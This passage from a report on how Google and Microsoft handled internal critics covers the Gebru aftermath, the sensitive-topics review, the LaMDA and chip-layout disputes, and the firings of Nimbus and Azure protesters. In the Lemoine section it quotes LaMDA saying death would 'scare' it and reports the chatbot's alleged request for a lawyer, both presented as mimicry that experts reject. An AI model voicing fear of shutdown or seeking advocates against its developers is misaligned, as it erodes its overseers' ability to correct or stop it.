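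Croak took over ten teams within Google Research, including Ethical AI, and reported to Dean. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Croak, a Black woman and a distinguished engineer, had done pioneering work on carrying voice calls over the internet, but none of her work dealt directly with AI ethics. Before the dispute, she had shown some interest in the Stochastic Parrots paper and asked Gebru for a copy. Gebru said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see someone she had admired and confided in lend legitimacy to what Dean had done.

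Several members of the Ethical AI team learned from the press that Croak was their new boss. In a video message, she called for more "diplomatic" conversations about the ways AI can harm people. The advice might have been sensible for a department full of mistrust, but it came after Gebru's exit and while Mitchell was still suspended, so it also suggested that Google saw its critics' manner as part of the problem.

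Google's legal team carried out the inquiry into Gebru's departure with an outside law firm, and the company declined to disclose the findings. More than 2,000 employees had asked for a fully public investigation. They received an apology for a lack of "sensitivity" but no ruling on whether Google had been wrong to force Gebru out or to block her paper. Alex Hanna tweeted that there had been "zero accountability" over the previous three months.

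Within a single day, staff read an apology for one co-lead's exit and learned that the other, Mitchell, had lost her job. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because a company with a good case against her might also have wanted to deal with all the bad news in one week. But it was a poor way to restore trust, which Pichai had promised to do in December.

### The "sensitive topics" review

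Google began tightening its control over research months before either woman left. Reuters reported the change on 23 December 2020, in an article that Insurance Journal also ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Three employees said the new procedure began that June. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects, in addition to the standard review for problems such as leaked trade secrets.

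The list of subjects included face analysis, the detection of people's feelings, and software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. The list also included China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, self-driving cars, systems that recommend content, and any study of bias in Google's own services. According to an internal web page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

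Google was already cautious about such work before 2020. In 2016 managers spent months debating whether to release the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning. Mitchell's first paper there, about software that detects smiles, required several rounds of meetings with lawyers, although she had picked smiles partly because people like them. The 2020 procedure formalized this caution and brought in public relations staff before the research began.

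Reuters found three papers that Google had asked its authors to soften.

- **Recommendation systems.** A senior manager told the authors of a paper on software that suggests content, as YouTube's does, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding "the real challenges". The draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead described how such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.
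- **Translation.** Reviewers asked for a milder reference to mistakes made by Google Translate. The published paper mentions only that the authors used the product and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations.
- **Memorised text.** Researchers had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The draft discussed possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law. The authors took that discussion out after company reviews, and one employee described a "long-haul" process of more than 100 emails.

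The edit about legal risks is the easiest to defend. A plaintiff could quote a Google paper in court as an admission that the company's models broke the law, and the edit left the technical finding in place for others to interpret. The change to the recommendation paper is much harder to justify, because it replaced a warning with something close to its opposite. Readers of the final version could not have known that its authors had expressed more concern in the draft.

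Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, objected to such edits in a long internal email. He complained that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in a paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology, which he compared to "Big Brother stepping in". Judging by the subject and date, this was probably the paper on memorised text.

Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Google declined to comment for the article. Earlier that month, Dean had said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, and that he was working on the review process because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". Three altered papers are few compared with 200, but reporters could find only the cases that someone leaked to them, and nobody can count the studies that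 researchers dropped after looking at the list of sensitive topics.

### What the 2021 rules changed

In his February memo, Dean promised a more streamlined publication process and firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Dean also addressed departures and diversity. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, human resources staff would review "sensitive" exits, and Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.

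| Change | What it allowed or required | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-topics review, June 2020 | Researchers could study a listed subject after consulting legal, policy and public relations staff | Whether those staff could veto a project or dictate its tone |
| Guidance on research priorities, February 2021 | Sensitive or commercial projects needed more input from lawyers and product teams | Which topics were "commercial", and who decided when authors and product teams disagreed |
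| Streamlined publication process, February 2021 | Google promised researchers a simpler route to approval | How a simpler route could include more reviewers |
| Exit procedures, February 2021 | Human resources staff would review sensitive departures | What made a departure sensitive, and whether the review could stop one |
| Diversity goals, February 2021 | Vice presidents and above would have part of their pay depend on diversity and inclusion | Which goals counted, and how much pay was at stake |

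As the press described them, these rules did not forbid any subject outright, so a researcher could still propose a study of bias in Google's search engine. The main improvement was that researchers might now hear objections before they started work, rather than six weeks after approval, as Gebru had. The drawback was that the people consulted would include the product teams whose work the research might criticise. Staff had already noticed resistance to work close to search and advertising, and the new guidance gave that resistance an official channel.

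As far as the press reported, the rules also didn't cover what an author could do if a reviewer was wrong. A right to see reviewers' comments in writing and respond to them would have addressed much of Gebru's complaint.

### Resignations

At least two engineers quit in protest at Gebru's treatment. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, left in January 2021. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left in early February and said Google had mistreated both Gebru and April Curley. Curley, a diversity recruiter at Google for six years, said the company had fired her for raising concerns about its record on race and gender.

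Samy Bengio, the most senior person to leave, was the least explicit about why. He had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, who considered him an ally, and he announced his resignation on 6 April 2021, effective 28 April. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Google AI Research Manager Quits After Two Ousted From Group* (2021), his farewell email mentioned diversity and inclusion among the things he had learned about running a large research team, but not the two women or the dispute. He went to Apple after about 14 years at Google.

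Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* presented his exit as a blow to the company after those dismissals. The link is plausible, since he had lost the ethics team to Croak in February, but he did not make it in his email. Unlike Baker and Kannan, who gave a clear public reason for leaving, Bengio left colleagues to guess at his. His departure also removed the manager most likely to support the next critic on his staff.

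Many people who stayed were also unhappy. Simonite found that some thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher but still considered Google's response clumsy. Others feared the company would now police their work more closely. Google replied that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more, and portrayed the Ethical AI team as a tiny part of that effort. One employee who had worked on product changes with Gebru and Mitchell disagreed, and said the most critical voices were the ones "where I have learned the most".

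### Conferences and researchers who refused Google's money

The organisers of FAccT, the conference that accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, removed Google from its list of sponsors. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies how AI affects society, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. When he applied in December 2020, he saw the Ethical AI team as a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. HBCU20x20, which connects students at historically Black colleges with employers, cancelled an agreement with Google after Curley described her firing.

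The sums were trivial for Google, but the refusals hurt its standing in a field where it had spent years hiring well-known researchers and sponsoring their meetings. Dean conceded in May 2021 that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. In April, several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal had proposed that industry researchers disclose who vetted their papers and how. Such a rule would have exposed the changes to the recommendation paper, but it would have applied only to authors submitting to journals that adopted it.

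### Google's control over publication in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Google merged Brain, the lab where Gebru and Mitchell had worked, with its London-based lab DeepMind. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, later made publishing harder. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that it had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, the newspaper reported in April 2025. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its rivals, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025).

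DeepMind now made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today. Those papers, the best known from 2017, described the design behind modern language models, which Google's competitors used to build their products. DeepMind replied that the rules prevent wasted effort because researchers learn early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us.

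Competition explains most of this. A six-month delay protects a lead over rivals, and it applies to harmless discoveries as much as to embarrassing ones. But competition does not explain a reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons, because rivals could copy little from them. On that point, the three former researchers described much the same pressure that researchers at Google had faced in 2020.

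In 2026 Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. These fears had some precedent, since Simonite had noted in 2021 that the responsible-AI staff in global affairs were closer to the company's business priorities than Gebru and Mitchell's team was.

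By November 2026 the dispute had spread from research papers to employees' speech in general. The Washington Post reported that many DeepMind employees in London had been required to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, as a condition of being hired. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee thought the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers with older contracts wanted theirs changed too.

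## Blake Lemoine and Satrajit Chatterjee at Google, 2022

Google dismissed two more internal critics in 2022. Blake Lemoine had told the press that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Satrajit Chatterjee had spent almost two years arguing through managers, committees and human resources that Google had overstated a scientific result. Colleagues who wondered whether it was safer to object inside the company than outside could now compare the two cases.

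### Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA

Lemoine was a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. His task was to test whether a chatbot called LaMDA produced hate speech, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Fires Engineer Who Claimed Company's AI Is Sentient*. Google had trained LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) on conversation and had not yet released it to the public.

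Silva's *Google fires engineer for saying its AI has a soul* reports that LaMDA produced text about itself in some of the conversations, including a line that death would "scare" it "a lot". Lemoine, who was also a Christian priest, concluded that he was talking to a person. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it.

Fortune (2022) reported that Google said ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reproduced a statement in which the company called his claim that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded" and said it had "worked to clarify that with him for many months". Google described these discussions as part of its "open culture". It apparently let him argue the point internally for months.

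Lemoine then consulted experts outside the company, according to *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience*. In early June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for allegedly sharing confidential information about the project with third parties. He announced the leave on 6 June in a blog post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work". He said the leave was connected to "an investigation of AI ethics concerns I was raising within the company" (CNN, 2022).

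BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* reported that he also compared his treatment with Margaret Mitchell's. Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company's AI system* reported that, in his experience, Google often used paid leave when it had decided to fire someone but did "not quite yet have their legal ducks in a row". The lesson he had drawn from earlier dismissals didn't make him quieter, and an employee who already expects to lose the job has less reason to hold back.

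The Washington Post published an interview with Lemoine on 11 June, and he posted long extracts from his conversations with LaMDA. He also took his concerns to a congressional office. Some weeks later he said he had found a lawyer for LaMDA at the chatbot's request. By his account, the lawyer came to his house, talked with the program and began filing on its behalf, and Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Google denied sending one, according to TechSpot's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*.

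Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July 2022. It said this was because he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

### Sentience and confidentiality

Most experts rejected Lemoine's claim. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. People often write and talk about fearing death, so a program trained on their conversations will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. His transcripts were therefore very weak evidence of sentience, but better evidence for the Stochastic Parrots paper's warning that people readily mistake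 fluent text for a sign of understanding. Gebru and Mitchell (2022) made that connection in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, within a week of the Post interview.

Lemoine still believed that some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him later. After his dismissal he also complained that LaMDA was biased, a more ordinary concern and much closer to the work Google had assigned him. According to Fortune, he told Insider that LaMDA suggested fried chicken and waffles when he asked it to imitate a Black man from Georgia.

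Whether Lemoine broke confidentiality is an easier question, because he openly published conversations with an unreleased product. According to TechPowerUp, he said he had shared a discussion with a co-worker, but that defence works only if LaMDA was a person. A company with no objection to his opinions might well have dismissed him for the same conduct. Google plainly had reason to dislike the publicity, but there is little evidence that confidentiality was a pretext.

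Google did not say publicly which disclosures it had punished. Lemoine had gone to outside experts, the public, a lawyer and a congressional office. The law may protect a report to government where it would not protect a press interview. Google put Lemoine on leave before most of the publicity, so quietly consulting outsiders had been enough to get him suspended. A colleague could be fairly sure that publishing transcripts would get them fired, but could not tell whether talking privately with congressional staff would.

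### The chip-layout paper

Chatterjee's dispute was about how to arrange the parts of a computer chip. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of which store data, and many more small components. Engineers have to place the macros before they can wire everything together. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer, which can slow the chip down and waste power. Skilled engineers can spend weeks or months arranging the macros.

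In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) applied reinforcement learning to the problem. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Their software divided the chip's surface into a grid and placed the macros one at a time. A second program then positioned the small components, and the software received a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout was. Over many repetitions, it learned which placements scored well. The team first trained it on 20 blocks from Google's own chips, a stage called pre-training, so that it would not start from scratch on each new design.

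Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their chip-design method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, co-wrote the paper, and Google was already using the method to design its AI chips, known as TPUs.

Chatterjee mainly asked whether the method beat older ones that needed less computing power. One of these, simulated annealing, starts from any arrangement and makes small random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps improvements but sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout.

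### The internal rebuttal

The fullest account of what happened inside Google is Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He swore that it was true, but it gives only his side of the lawsuit. He had a doctorate in chip-design software and had worked at Intel before joining Google in 2018 as a senior engineering manager. From late 2019, his duties included judging whether Google could sell the new method.

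In the summer of 2020, his team reported that the comparison with commercial software had been unfair. He alleges that more than a third of the runs with one rival tool had failed and that the chip team had counted the failures as wins for Google's method. The rival tools ran on their default settings, while the chip team adjusted its own software for each design. Even so, Google's method came first on only 13 of 20 designs, and that took eight different versions of it. In October, his team told Dean and others that simulated annealing "seems to reliably outperform" reinforcement learning.

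Google was then discussing a cloud computing deal, worth about $120 million, with a company that sold chip-design software. Chatterjee thought that exaggerated claims about the method might help Google win the deal, and in a November 2020 email thread with senior managers he raised "the possibility of potential fraud". One email he cites supports him less than he suggests. In it, Goldie proposed telling the company that Google did not want to turn the method into a product for now, and expected the company to infer that the method was not much better than its own. This was evasive, but it was unlikely to persuade the company that Google had a breakthrough.

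Two managers involved in Gebru's case took part in the thread. Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's ally, accused Chatterjee of undermining colleagues "behind their back". Megan Kacholia, who ordered Gebru to withdraw her paper that same month, defended Chatterjee. She agreed with Eli Collins, another vice president, who saw "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. Kacholia could evidently tolerate severe criticism of a flagship project, at least among managers.

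The managers suggested a joint study to settle the technical question. By March 2021 the study had shown that the two methods did about equally well on most designs, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the chip team reproduced the results.

A month later Google gave Chatterjee a written warning. After a complaint to human resources, the company found that he had criticised another team in an "unprofessional tone and manner" and made "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year. Collins, who had defended him in November, delivered the warning. Chatterjee says the investigators never asked him about the substance of his concerns.

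*Nature* published the paper in June 2021. Chatterjee alleges that Google had submitted it without the usual internal publication review. Dean had accused Gebru of not allowing enough time for that same review process. Chatterjee emailed Pichai to say that Dean had a conflict of interest and should step back from the matter, and Google did not dismiss him for it.

He and several colleagues then wrote a rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines", with help from outside scientists. They tested Google's method on public designs against RePlAce, an academic program that treats chip components like electric charges that push each other apart. RePlAce produced 26% better wire lengths with about 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing also beat Google's method in a six-hour run, even when Google's software had 48 hours of pre-training.

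Google set up a committee to decide whether the paper could be published. Its chairman reported to Dean through other managers, and Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent. The committee rejected the paper on 23 March 2022, and Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Google fired Chatterjee that month, soon after the committee's decision, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*. The company said publicly that it dismissed him for cause and that the rebuttal did not meet its standards for publication. Goldie and Mirhoseini called his complaints a campaign of misinformation. Chatterjee writes that Google told the court it fired him for "baselessly" alleging fraud to managers.

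Google therefore didn't deny that Chatterjee's accusations had led to his dismissal, but it disputed that they were reasonable. Some of his managers had thought his concern rational in 2020, which counts against calling it "baseless". But their emails defended his worry about overselling, and Collins wrote in the same thread that he saw researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them, but not cheating.

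Chatterjee sued in May 2022. In a tentative ruling on 19 July 2023, a California judge refused to throw out his claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. The judge had earlier dismissed other claims. At that stage a court decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it had occurred, so the ruling did not establish fraud or retaliation. The press has reported no verdict since.

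California law can protect an employee who tells a manager about a suspected legal violation, but it gives much less protection to someone who only thinks a colleague's experiment was poor. Using the word "fraud" brought Chatterjee closer to legal protection, but Google disciplined him for it. He says he avoided the word at a committee meeting in February 2022 because of the earlier warning.

### Later tests of Google's method

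Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the *Nature* results and reported in 2023 that their version did worse than human experts using standard tools. Google had withheld some details, so the researchers had to reconstruct parts of the software. According to The Register (2023), they also learned that Google had used commercial software to create a starting layout. One of the researchers, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to go with it.

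On 20 September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that its editors were investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. Google stood by the results. Goldie and Mirhoseini replied that Google had made chips with layouts produced by their method and was using them in its data centres.

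A year later *Nature* removed the warning without a public explanation and published an addendum in which the authors described their methods more fully. It never retracted the paper. Google published a long reply to its critics in late 2024 and said that *Nature* had found "entirely in our favor", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google had by then named the method AlphaChip.

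Google's reply raised several reasonable objections to the San Diego test. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised November 2025) reports new experiments run to answer them.

| Google's objection | What Cheng and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | They used the pre-trained model Google had released in 2024, and also trained their own | Pre-training helped with one large design that the software otherwise failed on, but annealing still did better |
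| Too little computing power | They ran 256 data-gathering processes instead of 26; Google had used 512 | Training was slower than Google's, though they argue that quality did not suffer |
| Training ended too early | They doubled the rounds of training from 200 to 400 | Without pre-training, the software still failed on one large design |
| Outdated chip technology | They added designs for newer, 7-nanometre chips | Annealing and human experts still did better |

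On one of the newer designs, the wires totalled 0.95 to 1.03 metres with Google's method (without pre-training), about 0.90 metres with annealing and 0.84 to 0.88 metres with a commercial tool. One result favoured Google. With the updated code, a good starting layout made little difference to wire length, whereas in the 2023 test it had shortened the wires by up to 10%, which suggested that the commercial software had given Google's method a hidden advantage.

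The critics had interests of their own. Markov (2023), who alleged selective reporting in the *Nature* paper, had worked at Google and at Synopsys, which makes competing design software, and was by then at Meta. The computing magazine that published a later version of his critique has since added a notice saying it is investigating how fully he disclosed such interests. The San Diego researchers published their test designs and scripts, so readers have to take much less of their work on trust.

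Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that Google has kept using the method for successive generations of its chips, and that the method designed more of the layout each time. This shows that the method produces usable layouts, but not that it beats the alternatives, which also produce working chips.

The dispute remains open in 2026, although the evidence favours the critics. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders, and Google has not published a comparison with older methods on public test designs. Chatterjee's technical doubts have held up well, but his allegation of fraud remains unproven, since honest researchers can also choose weak comparisons and become too attached to a result.

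### Whether the channel mattered

Both men lost their jobs, but objecting internally seems to have given them more time. Lemoine seems to have argued internally for months without being suspended. Chatterjee lasted 16 months after he first raised fraud with senior managers, and in that time he got a joint study and a committee hearing. In November 2021 a second human resources investigation even found that he had broken no policy, but objecting internally did not protect him in the end.

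The reason that protection ended is less clear. Chatterjee's plan to go to Pichai and the board looks like the cause because it came just before his dismissal, but he had already written to Pichai in June 2021 and kept his job for another nine months. Google said it dismissed him because he kept accusing colleagues of fraud after it had warned him to stop. Colleagues who believed Google would learn to criticise the experiment without questioning the motives of the people who ran it, while those who didn't would learn that internal review was safe only until it threatened a senior executive's reputation.

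The merits of the two claims did not seem to make a difference either. Google dismissed Lemoine over a claim that almost no expert accepted, and Chatterjee over a technical criticism that outsiders later largely supported. Staff could not have known that in 2022, because the outside tests and most of the emails in Chatterjee's complaint became public only the following year. At the time they mainly had press reports, a leaked draft of the rebuttal and Google's assurance that it had reviewed everything properly.

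The Lemoine and Chatterjee cases differ in too many ways to show what effect the choice of channel had. Chatterjee is better compared with Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a Google research scientist who supported the same rebuttal less conspicuously. Yazdanbakhsh had taken his name off an early report of the annealing results at his manager's request. In June 2021 he asked Chatterjee to put it back, and wrote that he was "afraid of retaliation from my managerial chain", since his manager was an author of the *Nature* paper. He went on to help write "Stronger Baselines". According to Chatterjee, Google denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion in April 2022, and his manager explained that he had spent considerable time on that paper "despite guidance to focus his efforts elsewhere".

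## Staff fired for protesting at Google and Microsoft, 2024–2025

In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people within a week over a protest inside its offices. The protesters objected to Google having the Israeli government as a customer and to how that government might use the company's technology. Microsoft dismissed nine people over similar protests in 2024 and 2025, and later conceded some of their claims.

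### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with AI tools and cloud computing under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021. The contract forbids both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). So even a sympathetic chief executive would have struggled to meet the protesters' demands.

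Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. However, training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's Ministry of Defense had access to Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects. Access does not prove military use, and most of the protesters probably had no way to find out what the ministry did with the tools. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers had worried the contract could be linked to human rights violations months before the company signed it.

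In 2022 Google told Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had campaigned against the Nimbus contract, to move to São Paulo within 17 days or lose her job. She resigned and filed a retaliation complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which dismissed it for lack of evidence. In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who had shouted at a conference in New York that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide".

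### The sit-ins and the dismissals

On 16 April 2024, the group No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) reported that the sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale lasted nearly ten hours.

Federal judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the most detailed account of the Sunnyvale sit-in when she summarised the dismissed workers' version of it in a later lawsuit. According to Legal Newsline, more than a dozen employees went up to a floor of executive offices, where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had left his office open and empty. Some used a banner taped inside his window to tell him to drop Project Nimbus. Security staff told the group they no longer had access and asked them to move to a common area on another floor. About ten left at once. Five stayed, read their demands over a livestream and refused several requests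 to leave, until police arrested them that evening. Police also arrested four people in New York.

Google fired 28 employees the next day. Its head of global security, Chris Rackow, wrote to staff that protesters had taken over office spaces, "defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). More dismissals followed, and by 23 April the organisers put the total at about 50.

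The police had arrested nine people, so about 40 of those dismissed had either left when asked or had never been part of the occupation. No Tech for Apartheid immediately said that the first 28 included people who had not directly taken part. In a complaint to the NLRB, the workers wrote that Google had fired people for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest (Claims Journal). Google replied that all 28 had been personally involved in disruption and that it had checked this more than once (Fortune, 2024). Google did not publish the evidence against each person.

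Colleagues could easily understand why Google had dismissed someone who occupied an executive's office and ignored orders to leave. They had much less information about why it had dismissed the other 40 or so. An employee who had stopped to take a leaflet, or sat nearby with a laptop, couldn't tell how close to the protest someone could be without risking dismissal.

### Pichai's memo

On 18 April, the day after the first dismissals, Sundar Pichai sent all staff a long memo, *Building for our AI future*. It dealt mostly with a reorganisation of Google's AI and hardware teams, and addressed dissent only in a closing section headed "Mission first". Pichai praised the company's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" and said it was important to preserve it. But Google was a business, he wrote, and staff should not disrupt colleagues, make them feel unsafe, treat their employer as a "personal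 platform", or "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work.

Pichai had apologised to staff after Gebru's exit in 2020. In 2024 he did not apologise, and he put limits on criticism in writing, which chief executives rarely do. Those limits went well beyond the reasons Rackow had given. Rackow objected to what people had done, such as blocking colleagues, and Pichai's ban on disrupting co-workers covers that. But Pichai also ruled out debating politics, which employees can do quietly over lunch, and making colleagues feel unsafe, which depends partly on the colleague.

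Pichai did not mention Nimbus, Israel or the sit-ins in the memo. Staff had to work out whether asking if Google should sell AI to a defence ministry counted as politics. The question was about the company's own business, and Google's published AI Principles then included a promise not to build technology whose purpose contravened human rights. But almost any answer involved an opinion on the war in Gaza. The memo was clearest about occupying offices, which few employees can have thought acceptable. They most needed guidance on posts and questions, where it was vaguest, so a cautious reader would have avoided the whole subject.

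Pichai justified the limits by citing Google's duty to be "an objective and trusted provider of information" to users everywhere. That is a fair reason to stop employees from taking sides in the company's name, but a weaker one for stopping them from arguing with one another about a contract. A protester could reply that supplying a government at war is not neutral either.

### Project Maven and Google's reputation for open debate

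Fortune (2024) called the memo a "dramatic turnabout" for a company where activism had been part of the culture since its early days. The best example is the 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to help with military intelligence and drone strikes. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Later that year it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing its values.

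Google had limited debate among staff before 2024. In 2017 the company fired James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo arguing that biological differences helped explain why fewer women worked in technology. In *Note to employees from CEO Sundar Pichai*, Pichai wrote that much of the memo was "fair to debate" but that parts broke the code of conduct by advancing harmful stereotypes. In 2019 Google introduced rules that discouraged a "raging debate over politics or the latest news story", according to Newsio. The 2024 memo, backed by 28 dismissals, therefore restated an existing policy.

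| | Project Maven, 2018 | Project Nimbus, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main form of protest | A letter, and resignations | Sit-ins, after petitions had failed |
| Support among staff | Thousands of signatures | More than 200 people in the protest group |
| What Google could do | Let the contract lapse | Break a contract that barred it from withdrawing service |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people |

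Any of these differences might explain Google's harsher response, so the comparison does not prove that the company had become less tolerant. A closer comparison is April 2026, when more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai to oppose military work for the Pentagon. They used the same orderly method as the Maven protesters, though with fewer signatures. Breese reported that Google signed a deal anyway and agreed that the Pentagon could use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google had already removed the ban on weapons work from its principles. There were no reports that it had dismissed anyone for signing the letter, so employees could still object this way, but they had less reason to think it would work.

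### Microsoft's dismissals

At Microsoft, the protests were against the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Current and former employees campaigned under the name No Azure for Apartheid.

| Date | Employees dismissed | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed | Organised a vigil on campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza |
| April 2025 | Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal | Interrupted executives at the company's 50th anniversary celebration |
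| May 2025 | Joe Lopez | Interrupted the chief executive's speech at a conference for software developers |
| 27 August 2025 | Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli | Joined a sit-in in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith |
| 28 August 2025 | Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan | Took part in demonstrations on campus |

Agrawal had already given notice, and Microsoft brought her departure forward, much as Google had done with Gebru. Police arrested seven people in Smith's office, of whom only Hattle and Fameli still worked for Microsoft, CTech reported. Smith said the company respected freedom of expression as long as people exercised it lawfully. Microsoft said it had dismissed two of the August protesters for serious policy violations, including demonstrations that "created significant safety concerns for our employees", according to JNS.

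The dismissal over the vigil is harder to explain as a response to disruption, because a gathering to mourn the dead interferes with work far less than shouting over a keynote speech does. Nasr, who helped start No Azure for Apartheid, told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the day after the vigil. The company said it had acted in line with internal policy. Staff could therefore infer that the company's tolerance for protest was low from the start.

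In May 2025 Microsoft said it had so far found no evidence that Azure or its AI had been used to harm people in Gaza, Fortune (2025) reported. That August, *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications revealed that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a new investigation. On 25 September Smith told staff that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from certain cloud storage and AI services. In November the company gave employees a new channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology.

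The dismissed protesters had been at least partly right, but Smith credited *The Guardian*'s reporting and did not offer them their jobs back. *Microsoft workers occupy HQ in protest against company’s ties to Israeli military* (Buncombe, 2025) reports that Microsoft had announced the investigation before employees occupied part of its campus on 20 August. The later sit-in in Smith's office therefore cannot have prompted it, though earlier protests may have added to the pressure. The journalists had relied partly on leaked company documents, so an employee could conclude that leaking secretly had achieved more than protesting openly, and at less risk.

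Microsoft kept its other work for Israel. A year after the protest, the organisers were still calling on it to cut all ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

### Protest about working conditions and protest about a product

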